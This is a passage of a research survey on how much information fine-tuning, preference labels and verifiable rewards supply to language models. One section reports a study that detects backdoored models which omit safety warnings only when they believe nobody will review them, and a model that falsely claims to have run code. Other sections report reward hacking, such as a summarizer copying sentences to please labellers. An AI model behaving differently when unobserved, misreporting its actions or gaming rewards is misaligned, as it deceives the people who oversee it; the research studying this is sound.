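The table shows programs for three base models. GSM8K is the set of school mathematics problems used earlier, and the translation task translates English to French. IFEval checks whether responses follow rules such as "use only lowercase".

| Base model | Task | Program length (bits) | Size | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo 3, 32 billion | GSM8K | 4,358 | 545 bytes | 72.2% |
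| Olmo 3, 32 billion | GSM8K | 1.2 million | 151 kilobytes | 78.4% |
| Olmo 3, 7 billion | Translation | 3,992 | 499 bytes | 34.4 BLEU |
| Olmo 3, 7 billion | GSM8K | 5 million | 625 kilobytes | 67.6% |
| Olmo 3, 7 billion | IFEval | 25 million | 3.1 megabytes | 68.5% |
| SmolLM3, 3 billion | GSM8K | 50 billion | 6.2 gigabytes | 58.4% |

With an empty prompt, the three models solved between 2.6% and 29.6% of the GSM8K problems. A program of 4,358 bits, no longer than a short paragraph of plain text, raised the largest model's score to 72.2%, higher than the 7-billion-parameter model reached with any program. Most of those bits may not concern mathematics, because the Python script for a prompt-based program takes 3,704 bits. If this program is prompt-based, as most of the shortest good ones are, its compressed prompt takes up only about 650 bits.

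The model can hardly have learned arithmetic from so few bits. Part of the gain probably came from learning what kind of output to produce. If so, the starting score understates what the model could already do. Translation improved similarly, from 22.6 to 34.4 BLEU.

Raising the score another 6 percentage points, to 78.4%, took a program about 275 times as long, and even the longest programs hardly improved on that. This agrees with the slow, steady gains that Raghavendra and colleagues found when they added fine-tuning examples. They took those gains as evidence against the hypothesis. Vergara-Browne and colleagues reply that a task may need very little information for a good score and a great deal for an excellent one, so any claim about how much information a task needs must specify the score.

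The shortest lengths also depend on which code is counted. Vergara-Browne and colleagues count the script but none of the Python libraries it calls, including those that run and train language models. In theory, choosing a different machine changes any complexity by at most a fixed number of bits, but that number could be far larger than 4,358. The program's length is therefore most useful for comparison with other programs written under the same rules.

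### What pre-training and post-training each contribute

To see where the short programs come from, Vergara-Browne and colleagues repeated the search with networks at three stages of development. With random weights, the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 never got above 1.1% on GSM8K or 26.6% on IFEval, whatever the program. After pre-training, its best scores were 67.6% on GSM8K, which took 5 million bits, and 68.5% on IFEval, which took 25 million. After post-training, lengthening the program beyond about 10,000 bits made little difference to the scores, and the length needed for the best mathematics score was about 500 times shorter than after pre-training alone.

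They conclude that pre-training makes it possible to adapt a model to reach high scores, and that post-training reduces the number of bits this takes. This fits InstructGPT, which needed no carefully worded prompt to do things that GPT-3 sometimes did when given one.

Post-training also raised SmolLM3's best score, from 58.4% to 82.8% on GSM8K and from 49.6% to 70.5% on IFEval. No program that Vergara-Browne and colleagues tried could get the pre-trained model to those higher scores. A better program might exist, but the results are equally consistent with post-training having added some ability.

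Some of this may be due to midtraining, which greatly improved Olmo 3's mathematics scores. Most of the experiments used base models from before that stage. If this comparison did too, the gain attributed to post-training includes whatever midtraining contributed. For SmolLM3, that would include the later stages of pre-training, 3.2 trillion tokens in all.

The figure of 50 billion bits for SmolLM3 also overstates how many bits the model needed, before post-training, to acquire the ability. It is almost exactly the size of the model's 3 billion weights at 16 bits each, so the program is presumably a complete fine-tuned copy of the model. A program could produce the same copy by storing the training set, which takes only about 30 million bits, and repeating the training exactly. The true requirement is then more than a thousand times smaller than the published figure, and much closer to the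 figures for Olmo 3.

A more serious problem is that both models' post-training included training data for GSM8K and for the kinds of rule in IFEval, which Vergara-Browne and colleagues acknowledge could explain part of the fall in program length. To separate this effect, they drew the same curves for translation and for e-SNLI, a task about whether one sentence follows from another, but they give no numbers for these curves and draw no conclusion from them. The five-hundredfold fall was therefore measured on a task that post-training had specifically covered, and the fall may be smaller for other tasks.

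Even on a new task, a post-trained model gets its short programs partly because post-training has already put information into the weights. If $\theta_0$ are the weights before post-training and $\theta_1$ the weights after it, then

$$C(T_\delta \mid \theta_0) \le C(T_\delta \mid \theta_1) + K(\theta_1 \mid \theta_0) + \text{constant}$$

where $K(\theta_1 \mid \theta_0)$ is the length of the shortest program that turns the old weights into the new ones. A program for the base model can always carry out the post-training first and then do what the program for the post-trained model does. The second term drops out of the comparison between the two models, although SmolLM3's post-training data came to about 150 gigabytes before compression. Spread over thousands of tasks this may be a bargain, but for school mathematics alone the 30 million bits of examples would be far cheaper.

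### The search that program length leaves out

Program length measures only the finished program, not the data or search used to find it. Vergara-Browne and colleagues trained every adapter on the full dataset, and for the programs based on examples they tried sets of 8 to 32,768 examples at two learning rates. A short program found this way shows how little added information the model needs to perform the task. But someone with only a handful of examples, and no way of knowing which would work best, may be unable to find that program.

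For IFEval, the training examples depended on post-training. Vergara-Browne and colleagues had the 32-billion-parameter Olmo 3 Think write ten answers to each of 15,000 prompts, then kept the 37,000 distinct answers that passed the checks. Olmo 3 Think had already been trained on these prompts with reinforcement learning, so the programs for the base models could benefit from that compute-intensive process, which is not counted in their length.

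It is also unclear how close the curves come to the true minimum. Vergara-Browne and colleagues combined two approaches by storing a few examples together with a small set of numbers that adjusted the effect of each training step. The combination gave no clear improvement, either because the curves were already nearly as good as possible or because the combination was a poor one.

### Measuring elicitation in parameters

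*Quantifying Elicitation of Latent Capabilities in Language Models* (2025) measures adaptation by how many of a model's weights must change, rather than by the length of a program. Training 10 to 100 randomly chosen weights closed as much as half of the performance gap between the pre-trained model and a fully fine-tuned one, and training thousands to tens of thousands closed 95% of it. Across several model families and kinds of task, the share of the gap closed followed a logistic curve as more weights were trained, rising slowly, then steeply, then levelling off.

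At 16 bits each, 100 weights hold 1,600 bits. The 4,358-bit program is longer than one with an empty prompt by a similar amount, 1,406 bits. The models and tasks differ, so the match may be a coincidence, but in both cases the first large gain takes only in the low thousands of bits. Reinforcement learning has even worked with an adapter of 13 parameters. Like program length, the number of trained weights doesn't include the data used to find their values.

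### Excess description length

Storing training examples also means storing their incidental details, such as the names in a word problem. Donoway, Joren and colleagues (2026), in *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors*, propose a measure that leaves out whatever doesn't help with new examples. They explain it with two people, Alice and Bob, who have identical copies of a model and the same $n$ questions. Only Alice has the answers. She encodes the first answer using the model's prediction and sends it to Bob, and both then train their copies on it before she encodes the next. The total number of bits she sends is

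$$\text{MDL} = \sum_{i=1}^{n} \ell(\theta_{i-1};\, x_i, y_i)$$

where $\ell$ is the prediction loss on answer $y_i$ to question $x_i$, and $\theta_{i-1}$ are the weights after the first $i-1$ examples. The programs that store training examples use the same coding scheme, except that they have to include the questions as well. Even the trained model will find some answers hard to predict, so the excess description length (EDL) subtracts its average loss on new examples, $L_{\text{test}}(\theta^*)$, once for each answer:

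$$\text{EDL} = \text{MDL} - n\, L_{\text{test}}(\theta^*)$$

The remainder is the information that the model absorbed and can use on questions it hasn't seen. Suppose two models learn from 1,000 yes-or-no answers. Both start by guessing, which takes 1 bit per answer, and end at 0.1 bits. If one drops to 0.1 after 20 answers, Alice sends 118 bits, and subtracting 100 (1,000 answers at 0.1 bits each) leaves an EDL of 18. If the other takes 500 answers, she sends 550 bits and the EDL is 450. Tests before and after training would show no difference between them, but the first model needed 1/25 as much information, as one would expect if it already had most of the ability.

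Random answers show how EDL differs from program length. Alice has to send a full bit for each answer, so a program storing them would be long, but the EDL is about zero because training doesn't help the model predict new random answers. EDL depends on the training method, and it can be negative if training makes the model worse on new examples. Learning the required answer format also produces a burst of early gains, which is easy to mistake for the start of learning the task.

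*Bits That Count* (2026) applies the measure to arithmetic, reading comprehension, science questions and other tasks. When a model already had the relevant ability, a few bits from a single example were often enough to reach a large share of its best performance. Teaching a new ability to a comparable level took orders of magnitude more bits. Controlled experiments in the paper link this difference to what the model had learned beforehand.

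Those experiments matter because a low EDL doesn't prove that the model already had the ability. Donoway and colleagues show with a toy model that one example can remove many bits of uncertainty about an underlying rule, so a new skill like the invented cipher might also have a low EDL.

### Using controls to find hidden behaviour

How easy a behaviour is to bring out can only be judged by comparison. Kane, Jiao and colleagues (2026) built their method around such comparisons in *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning*. They gave copies of Qwen3-8B five bad behaviours, such as leaving out warnings about obvious dangers, which appeared only when the instructions implied that nobody would review the answer. Each copy had a control without the behaviour. Ten standard attacks, such as supplying the first words of the answer, failed to distinguish the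 copies from their controls.

The researchers then trained each pair on 450 open examples of the habit, updating a random 5% of the weights. After this training, the model with the hidden habit showed it more strongly than its control in all five pairs. When too few weights were updated, neither model learned anything, and when too many were updated, both learned the habit and the difference disappeared.

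Kane and colleagues also tested a behaviour that nobody had deliberately trained into the model. An earlier search had found prompts that made Qwen3.6-35B-A3B falsely claim to have run code, but none that made it lash out at users or recommend hard drugs. When they trained 5% of an adapter's weights, false claims reached 64% of their level with the whole adapter, while the other two behaviours stayed at zero. This comparison is less controlled than the one between paired models, because safety training may have made anger and drug advice harder to teach. An auditor must also guess roughly what to look for before writing the examples, although examples of a related behaviour were enough to distinguish seven other altered models from the original.

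## Human preference labels: how many are needed and how to choose them

Program length doesn't measure the work of finding good training data. For preference labels, people do most of that work, and researchers have tried since 2017 to learn more from each judgement. Tasks have needed from a few hundred to tens of thousands of labels, and the number depends heavily on which responses people compare.

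### Label counts from robots to summaries

In an early demonstration outside language, *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) trained controllers for simulated robots by asking people which of two video clips, each a second or two long, was better. A reward model learned from the answers, and the controllers were trained to maximise its scores while more labels came in. With 700 labels, the controllers nearly matched those trained on the true reward in eight tasks. With 5,500 labels, results on Atari games were mixed. A one-legged robot learned to do backflips, a task with no ready-made reward function, from 900 labels that the researchers gave in under an hour.

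These networks needed few labels because the reward model can score any amount of practice without further help from people, and practice is easy to generate in a simulator. In one driving game, 1,300 labels guided the learning over 4 million frames of play. Pre-training didn't contribute, because the networks started from random weights.

Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues applied the method to a 774-million-parameter version of GPT-2 in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019). Labellers saw four continuations of a passage of fiction and picked the most cheerful one or, in a second task, the most vividly descriptive. After the model was trained on 5,000 choices for each task, people preferred its continuations to the original model's 88% of the time for cheerfulness and 86% for description. A choice among four carries at most 2 bits, so the labels for each task held at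 most 10,000 bits, or 1.25 kilobytes. Training on 20,000 choices brought no clear improvement. Pre-training probably did help here, since earlier work had found that pre-trained models can learn to recognise sentiment from very few examples.

Summarisation went less well. With 60,000 labels, the model mostly learned to copy whole sentences, which it did 71% of the time from Reddit posts and 98% of the time from news articles. Labellers still preferred its summaries of Reddit posts to human-written ones 96% of the time. Copying is an easy way to be accurate, and a labeller in a hurry can check for it quickly. The model had learned to produce what the labellers rewarded, which wasn't quite what the researchers wanted. When choosing among four summaries, the researchers agreed with each other about 60% of the time but with the labellers only 46% of the time.

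In *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues supervised their labellers much more closely and raised agreement between labellers and researchers to 77% on choices between two summaries. They collected 64,832 comparisons of summaries of Reddit posts. People preferred the resulting 1.3-billion-parameter model's summaries to the original posters' own 61% of the time, compared with 43% for a model ten times as large that had learned only by imitating the posters' summaries. The posters had written their summaries casually, so this result doesn't show that a comparison is worth more than a good demonstration. Having already used thousands of hours of labellers' time, the researchers could not also collect an equivalent set of high-quality demonstrations.

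Between 8,000 and 64,000 labels, each doubling of the number of labels raised the reward model's accuracy at predicting labellers' choices by about 1.1 percentage points, while doubling the model's size raised it by about 1.8. The first doubling of labels takes 8,000 extra labels and the third takes 32,000, so the gain per extra label falls by three quarters.

A large set of labels can be less useful than a small one if it covers the wrong responses. *Training Language Models with Language Feedback at Scale* (2023) reports an example from summarization. A reward model trained on 5,000 of the project's own labels predicted held-out choices from the same source 73.4% of the time, while one trained on 90,000 labels from Stiennon and colleagues' dataset predicted the same choices 68.6% of the time.

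### When training pushes a reward model too far

A reward model is most reliable on responses like the ones people labelled. Reinforcement learning moves the language model away from those responses, so high scores increasingly reflect the reward model's mistakes. Stiennon and colleagues trained several summarization models against an early reward model, letting some drift much further from where they started than others. A little training improved the summaries, but with more training people liked them less and less, and eventually higher reward model scores went with worse summaries.

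It is expensive to trace this decline with human judges. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, replaced them with a "gold" reward model whose scores counted as the truth. It labelled pairs of responses, a second reward model learned from those labels, and a language model trained against the second one. The gold score then followed a simple law:

$$R(d) = d\,(a - b \log d)$$

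Here $d$ is the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model, and $a$ and $b$ are fitted constants. The gold score peaks at $d = e^{a/b - 1}$ and returns to its starting value at $d = e^{a/b}$, only about 2.7 times as far from the start.

With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, reward models of every size did little better than chance. Beyond that, more labels raised the gold score and reduced over-optimisation. Extra labels therefore make a reward model more accurate and let training go further before quality falls. However, *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) shows that a more accurate reward model doesn't always produce a better language model, because even an accurate one can give nearly equal scores to all of the language model's responses, which provides little to learn from.

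The obvious remedy is to label new responses as the model changes. When Christiano and colleagues collected labels only at the beginning of training, one agent playing the video game Pong learned to avoid losing points but not to score, which led to endless volleys. Ziegler and colleagues compared fresh labels with the same number of labels on the original model's responses. People preferred the summaries from the model trained with fresh labels about 65% of the time, but fresh labels made no difference on the style tasks.

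Labels collected during training are harder to manage. Ziegler and colleagues often discovered that a labeller was doing poor work only after the reward model had been trained on it. They recommended collecting labels in large batches instead, as Stiennon and colleagues later did.

### Google DeepMind's comparison of four algorithms

In *Efficient Exploration at Scale*, Asghari, Chute and colleagues (2026) tested how much fresh responses and a careful choice of pairs can reduce the number of preference labels needed. They started from a 9-billion-parameter Gemma model after SFT and used 200,000 varied prompts, with one label per prompt. The table shows how their four algorithms differ.

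| Algorithm | Pair sent for a label | When the models change |
|---|---|---|
| Offline | Two responses from the starting model | Once, after all the labels are in |
| Periodic | Two responses from the latest model | After every 25,600 labels, retraining from the starting weights |
| Online | Two at random from 16 responses by the current model | After every 64 labels |
| Information-directed | The two of those 16 whose comparison the reward model is least sure about | After every 64 labels |

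Offline labels become less useful as training proceeds because they compare the starting model's responses, and the improved model no longer writes many responses like those. Labeling pairs of the current model's responses avoids this problem.

The online algorithms also use each label more than once. After 64 new labels, the algorithm updates the reward model and has it score all 16 responses to each prompt. The language model then learns from the labelled pair and from the pair with the highest and lowest scores. It next does the same kind of training on 64 more prompts for which nobody has labelled anything. For a response $y$ to a prompt $x$, the main part of each update is

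$$\big(p - \tfrac{1}{2} + \epsilon\big)\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)$$

where $p$ is the reward model's probability that $y$ beats the other response in its pair, and $\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)$ is the change in the weights that makes $y$ more likely. If $p$ is 0.8, the better response gets a push of 0.3 and the worse one a push of −0.3. The small constant $\epsilon$, which Asghari and colleagues call an affirmative nudge, tilts both upwards. With $\epsilon$ at an invented value of 0.05, the pushes become 0.35 and −0.25.

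Without the nudge, performance rose for a while and then collapsed. The paper doesn't explain why the nudge works, but it may prevent probability from shifting to other responses, the problem described earlier for DPO, by keeping the model's usual kinds of response likely. A second part of the update keeps the model close to a running average of its recent weights. This lets the model move steadily away from the starting model, whereas a penalty for differing from the starting model would limit that movement.

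The fourth algorithm chooses informative pairs by estimating where its reward model is uncertain. Asghari and colleagues added 100 small networks to the reward model, each with different random starting weights, and trained them all on the same labels. The networks' predictions converge only where the labels determine the answer, so variation among them indicates uncertainty. For each prompt, the algorithm picks the pair from the 16 responses for which the predictions vary most.

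An average prediction of 50% does not always mean that the networks disagree. If all 100 networks give each response an even chance of being preferred, the label is a coin toss and the reward model can learn nothing useful from it. If half of them give the first response a 90% chance and the other half give it 10%, the average is still 50%, but the label provides about 0.53 bits of evidence about which networks are right. In one example, the prompt asked whether a remark about drinking water was positive or negative. The least informative pair of responses was "Positive." and "Positive sentiment.", and the most informative was "positive" and "Neutral."

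With fewer than 20,000 labels, information-directed exploration matched offline RLHF with 200,000. Asghari and colleagues also project a 1,000-fold gain, with a million labels doing the work of a billion. This is an extrapolation from curves of the form

$$w(n) = 1 - \tfrac{1}{2}\,(n/a)^{-b}$$

where $w$ is the share of comparisons won against the starting model after $n$ labels, and $a$ and $b$ are fitted separately for each algorithm. A gain that grows from 10-fold at 20,000 labels to 1,000-fold at a million implies that $b$ is a little more than twice as large for exploration as for offline RLHF. If it were exactly twice as large, the gain at a million would be 500-fold. No run went beyond 200,000 labels, so the projection extends the offline curve to 5,000 times as many labels as anyone tested.

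### What the simulated labels leave untested

A reward model, not people, supplied all of these labels. It was trained on real human feedback and based on Gemini 1.5 Pro, which is much larger than the Gemma model. The reward model scored the two responses, used the Bradley-Terry formula to turn the scores into a probability that one beats the other, and drew the winner at random with that probability. The same reward model then calculated the win rates.

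Asghari and colleagues argue that their results are more likely to carry over to people because their judge is much larger than the models in training, so its choices, like people's, are too complex for those models to reproduce exactly. But this judge has one fixed set of preferences, and its errors follow the formula that the learner assumes. Christiano and colleagues found that human labels were 50–100% as efficient as simulated ones on most robot tasks. A loss of that size would not cancel a tenfold gain, especially since noise would hurt offline RLHF too. Noisy labels might hurt exploration more, however, if people find it hardest to judge the pairs on which the 100 networks disagree.

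A more serious problem is that the experiment can't detect over-optimisation against the judge. If the Gemini reward model scores confident answers higher than people would, a learner that makes better use of labels would learn this bias sooner, and its win rate would rise as if it had improved. Having people compare the final models would test for this, but Asghari and colleagues report no such comparison. They also omit many of the details needed to repeat the work.

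The label count also excludes computation. The online algorithms generate at least 32 responses for every label. Real labellers would also have to keep up with a model that changes after every 64 judgements.

### How much comes from choosing the pairs

Asghari and colleagues say that earlier work on exploration reported gains of 2 to 5 times on narrower sets of prompts. Choosing pairs by disagreement among reward models doesn't always help. Christiano and colleagues tried it in 2017 with three reward models, and on some tasks it did worse than choosing at random.

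Zhang, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Data-dependent Exploration for Online Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, found a modest benefit from adding a bonus for responses unlike those already compared. They ran three rounds of DPO on an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, collecting labels on new responses in each round, again with a reward model as both labeller and judge. Plain DPO raised the win rate from 62.4% after the first round to 72.5% after the third, and adding the bonus raised the final figure to 74.1%. The bonus made a larger difference on programming problems, where the program that passed more tests won the comparison. The share of medium-difficulty problems solved rose from 14.5% with plain DPO to 18.8% with the bonus. This result avoids the circularity of evaluating a model with the same reward model that labelled its training data.

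Li and Yan (2025), in *Towards Efficient Online Exploration for Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback*, show mathematically how exploration can waste labels. In their example, there are three possible answers, of which A is good and B and C are equally poor. One existing algorithm favours answers whose quality relative to a fixed standard is uncertain. If the standard is A, and the algorithm has not yet tried A, both B and C look promising, so it repeatedly compares them with each other. This gives no information about how either compares with A. With rewards between 0 and 1 and a drift penalty $\beta$ of 0.1, this has about a one in six chance of continuing for 11,000 rounds.

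Comparing every new answer with one from the starting model doesn't reliably solve the problem. If the starting model is poor, the new answer nearly always wins, so the label is predictable and provides almost no information. Li and Yan instead compare an answer from the current model with one from the previous round's model, so the baseline improves along with the model. They prove that this avoids the exponentially long delays, but only in a simplified setting without prompts.

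### Why more of the usual data adds little

Hou, Du and colleagues (2024), in *Does RLHF Scale?*, concluded that RLHF benefits less from additional data and compute than pre-training does. They trained a 9-billion-parameter GLM model on more than 200,000 prompts against a fixed reward model. The reward kept rising, while scores on mathematics and coding rose quickly at first and then hardly moved. This plateau concerned prompts, not labels, although Asghari and colleagues cite the paper as evidence that extra preference data brings little. Extra prompts bring no new human judgements, so they can't correct the reward model's errors. *Exploring Data Scaling Trends and Effects in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) even reports a decline when the share of newly collected training data rose from 10% to 20% or 50%, and suggests that good prompts are scarce.

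Hou and colleagues had reward models pick the best of up to 64 solutions to mathematics problems, and those trained on more data picked better ones. Adding new questions helped more than adding more solutions to the same questions. However, the labels in that test marked solutions as right or wrong, so the result may not hold for preferences. On a test of general chat, a reward model with 9 billion parameters gave better results than one with 32 billion. Hou and colleagues suspect that the larger model had fitted the noise in people's judgements.

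The total gains from reinforcement learning were small. It raised the 9-billion-parameter model's average on five benchmarks from 50.7 after SFT to between 52 and 54. With a 32-billion-parameter reward model, the average gain on reasoning tests was 4.4 points for the 9-billion-parameter model and 1.9 for a 200-billion-parameter model. The larger model may have had less room to improve, or the reward model may have been too weak to distinguish its good answers from its best ones.

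### Dividing a budget between demonstrations and preference labels

Anyone with a fixed budget must also decide how much of it to spend on preference labels. Raghavendra, Kang and Ritter (2025), in *Balancing the Budget*, tested this with more than 1,000 training runs on Llama and Qwen models of up to 8 billion parameters. They divided budgets of 100 to 20,000 examples between SFT and preference training (mostly DPO) on four tasks: summarizing, giving helpful answers, following precise instructions and solving school mathematics problems.

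Below 1,000 examples, using only demonstrations worked best. As the total grew, the best mixture contained a larger share of preference data, often three preference pairs for every demonstration. The split could matter more than the total. On three of the tasks, 5,000 examples with 25% demonstrations did as well as 20,000 with 75% demonstrations. In mathematics, though, even the best mixture was only modestly better than demonstrations alone.

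Leaving out demonstrations worked badly, especially in mathematics. The base model often answered a problem with a single word or phrase, even when its instructions asked for worked steps. DPO penalises large departures from the starting model, which makes it hard to teach a style the model rarely uses. Weakening the penalty helped slightly. After training on 10,000 preference pairs, the model showed some step-by-step reasoning in a hand-checked sample of 50 answers, but it had not learned the required format. Training on demonstrations first, with a tenth of the budget or less, largely solved the problem and improved scores on tests such as GSM8K by 15 to 20%.

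These comparisons assume that a demonstration and a preference pair cost the same, which is roughly right for short answers. Raghavendra and colleagues cite estimates of $0.50 to $1.00 for a demonstration written by a person and $0.67 for a human preference label. When GPT-4o produced the demonstrations and labels for their mathematics data, a demonstration cost $0.0023 and a preference label $0.0011. The gap is presumably wider for long answers, because writing one takes much longer than reading two. When the researchers varied the relative price, demonstrations alone were better only when the budget was small or demonstrations were much cheaper than labels.

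At similar prices, demonstrations supply far more bits than preference labels, yet larger budgets still favoured preference data. This is further evidence that the number of bits is a poor guide to usefulness. The comparison isn't quite fair to demonstrations, though, because each preference pair also contains two complete responses, and DPO learns from their text as well as from the label.

At $0.67 a label, using 20,000 labels instead of 200,000 would save about $120,000, and the billion labels in DeepMind's projection would cost $670 million. Raghavendra and colleagues used only fixed sets of preference pairs and did not generate fresh responses or search for informative ones. If those two methods help as much with real labels as they did with simulated ones, the best split between demonstrations and preferences should shift further towards preferences, though a model that never writes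 out its working would still need some demonstrations first.

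## Learning from right-or-wrong rewards: few bits, large gains

When a program marks an answer right or wrong, the mark provides at most one bit of information, like a preference label. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, a model may write tens of thousands of tokens to get that bit, whereas in pre-training it learns from every token. Yet reinforcement learning doubled Olmo 3's score on following precise instructions.

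### The case that rewards carry too little information

Toby Ord made this case in an October 2025 essay for the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative. The essay is also the source of the earlier figure of about 3 bits per token for pre-training. As a check, Ord assumes that GPT-4 has about $10^{12}$ parameters, which can store $3 \times 10^{13}$ bits, and that it was trained on $10^{13}$ tokens. This again gives 3 bits per token. However, experiments cited by Thinking Machines weaken the check because they found that networks can hold only about 2 bits per parameter. At that rate, GPT-4 could have kept only 0.2 bits per token.

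Rewards come much more rarely, with only one right-or-wrong verdict per response. DeepSeek's reasoning model R1 wrote about 12,000 tokens for each AIME problem when it was first released, and a version from May 2025 wrote about 23,000, so the reward provides less than 1 bit per 10,000 tokens. Ord guesses that a model writes about a million tokens for software tasks that take a person an hour or two, which lowers the rate to less than 1 bit per million. These rates are at least 30,000 and 3 million times lower than 3 bits per token. Models have since moved on to longer tasks, so the gap is probably wider now for the hardest ones.

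Ord presents these figures as upper limits on what a model could learn rather than measurements of what it does learn. He suspects that the shortage of information limits the breadth of a model's abilities. Reinforcement learning can make a model extremely good at the tasks it practises, as it did with DeepMind's game-playing agents, but practice on one Atari game usually made it harder for an agent to learn another.

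### Information and the pass rate

The amount of information in a reward also depends on how often the model succeeds. Suppose the answer to a problem is a single token, and the model gives the right one with probability $p$, its pass rate. A demonstration reveals the answer and carries $-\log_2 p$ bits. A reward reveals only whether the model's own guess was right, which on average carries

$$H(p) = -p\log_2 p - (1-p)\log_2(1-p)$$

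bits. At a pass rate of one in a thousand, the demonstration carries about 10 bits and the reward 0.011. At one half, each carries one bit.

| Pass rate | Demonstration (bits) | Reward (bits) | Chance that 8 attempts include both right and wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100,000 | 16.6 | 0.0002 | 0.008% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 10.0 | 0.011 | 0.8% |
| 10% | 3.3 | 0.47 | 57% |
| 50% | 1.0 | 1.0 | 99% |
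| 90% | 0.15 | 0.47 | 57% |

In the last row, the reward's figure is higher than the demonstration's only because the two figures cover different cases. The demonstration's figure covers only the case in which the model's most probable answer is right, while the reward's figure averages over success and failure. A verdict on one guess can't give more information about the right answer than the answer itself, because anyone who knows the answer can mark any guess.

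The last column matters because group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a widely used method, learns from differences in reward between attempts at the same problem. It subtracts the group's average reward from each attempt's reward and uses the result to make that attempt more or less likely. If two of eight attempts succeed, the average is 0.25, so each success gets a value of 0.75 and each failure −0.25, before any rescaling. If all eight succeed or all eight fail, every value is zero and the model learns nothing from the group. At a pass rate of one in a thousand, this happens to more than 99% of groups of eight. *Self-Distilled Reasoner* lists this loss of signal among GRPO's drawbacks, along with the need for eight or more attempts per problem.

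A model that almost never succeeds at a task therefore needs another kind of training first. Prediction loss on text tends to fall by a similar amount with each tenfold increase in training, which suggests that going from one success in 100,000 to one in 10,000 takes roughly as much work as going from one in 100 to one in 10. Rewards provide useful amounts of information only in the last part of this improvement. Pre-training and demonstrations can cover the earlier part, as SFT did for the film quotation that Qwen3-8B never produced by itself.

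### How small an adapter can be

If rewards carry little information, a small adapter should be able to store everything a model learns from them. Thinking Machines tested this by training Llama-3.1-8B with reinforcement learning on school and competition mathematics. Rank-1 adapters reached the same peak score as training all the weights, but in SFT on large datasets, low-rank adapters fell behind once they reached capacity. The researchers chose Llama over Qwen because Qwen's pre-training data included material that improves mathematical performance, which makes it harder to measure what reinforcement learning adds.

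The competition run used about 10,000 problems with 32 rollouts each. At one bit per rollout, the rewards held at most 320,000 bits, while the rank-1 adapter had 3 million parameters. A short argument supports the figure of about one bit. The update from a rollout $y$ is

$$G = A\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)$$

where $A$, the advantage, is the rollout's reward minus the group's average. The gradient $\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)$ can be computed from the model and its own rollout, without knowing what the reward favours. Only $A$ depends on that, so

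$$I(G; R \mid \text{history}) \le H(A)$$

$R$ is the unknown rule that assigns rewards, $I$ is the information the update gives about that rule, and $H(A)$ is the entropy of the advantage. The limit doesn't grow with model size or rollout length, and it is zero for a model that never succeeds.

Even 320,000 bits is an overestimate, because all 32 verdicts on a problem depend on the same correct answer. Someone with a list of the 10,000 correct answers could reproduce every reward. Suppose, for illustration, that the model initially gave the right answer one time in eight. Each correct answer would then carry 3 bits, and the whole run would provide 30,000 bits.

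This limit applies to what the model can learn about the goal. Training can change the weights by much more, because accidental details of each rollout also affect them. The limit applies only to methods that update in this way. Thinking Machines points out that an algorithm that trains the model to predict the results of its actions could learn much more from each attempt.

Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters*, made the adapter far smaller. Their version, TinyLoRA, changes a weight matrix $W$ to

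$$W' = W + U\Sigma\Big(\sum_{i=1}^{u} v_i P_i\Big)V^\top$$

The matrices $U$, $\Sigma$ and $V$ come from $W$ and describe the directions in which it acts most strongly. The $P_i$ are fixed random matrices. Training adjusts only the $u$ numbers $v_i$, and all the layers can share them. Thirteen such numbers at 16 bits each take 26 bytes.

Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct was trained on the 7,500 problems of GSM8K, with three passes and four rollouts per problem. With 13 trained parameters, the model scored 91% after reinforcement learning and 83% after SFT. With 120 parameters, the scores were 95% and 84%. SFT needed updates 100 to 1,000 times larger to do as well as reinforcement learning.

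The gain from the 13 parameters is unclear because the paper gives two starting scores for what it names as the same model, 76% in the text and 88.2% in the results table. The table lists 76.0% for the version with 3 billion parameters. Reinforcement learning added 15 points if the model started at 76%, but about 3 if it started at 88.2%, in which case SFT made the model worse. The runs in the table used different training problems, and its starting scores come from another group's evaluation, so different prompts may also explain part of the discrepancy.

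Uncertain baselines are a wider problem in this literature. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu compared the baseline scores in reinforcement learning papers with official or standardised results for the same models and found discrepancies. They argue that a claimed improvement in reasoning should at least beat what a few worked examples in the prompt achieve without further training.

On a broader set of six mathematics tests, training 13 parameters raised the 7-billion-parameter model's average from 40.3% to 50.1%, about two thirds of the gain from training all the weights. Llama models needed roughly ten times as many trained parameters as Qwen models to reach the same performance, and barely improved with fewer than five trained parameters. Morris and colleagues suggest that the model already contained the knowledge needed and that training changed only its style, for instance by making its solutions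 longer.

### Whether the few bits are the right ones

The reply to Ord's argument, sketched earlier, is that a reward's few bits all concern success, while most of the bits in text do not. Training on a page of text adjusts the weights to predict thousands of incidental details at once, which can easily outweigh any adjustment towards solving the task. A reward adjusts the weights only towards success, so a few dozen steps can produce a large improvement. On this account, reinforcement learning works when the model is only a few bits away from the desired behaviour, and it couldn't teach a language from scratch. Midtraining on worked reasoning then helps by bringing the model closer to that behaviour before the rewards begin. Ord partly agrees, noting that the exact wording of a hasty comment on a discussion board has little value.

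Morris and colleagues explain their results in a similar way. When a model makes several attempts at a problem, the features that distinguish the successes recur and add up, while incidental differences in wording cancel out. A demonstration doesn't indicate which of its tokens matter, so SFT has to fit them all, and 13 parameters are too few for that. This explanation is plausible, but the experiment also varied the source of the training text. SFT used solutions from the dataset, while reinforcement learning used the model's own, and the researchers note that SFT on a model's own output might behave differently.

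Even if the rewards carry the right information, obtaining them takes a lot of computation. At a thousand tokens per rollout, the 320,000 rewards in the Llama experiment would require the model to generate 320 million tokens, more than 400 times as many as LIMA's entire training set. Models also generate text more slowly than they process existing text in pre-training. Reinforcement learning is therefore sample-efficient when measured in problems or checked answers, but not in tokens processed.

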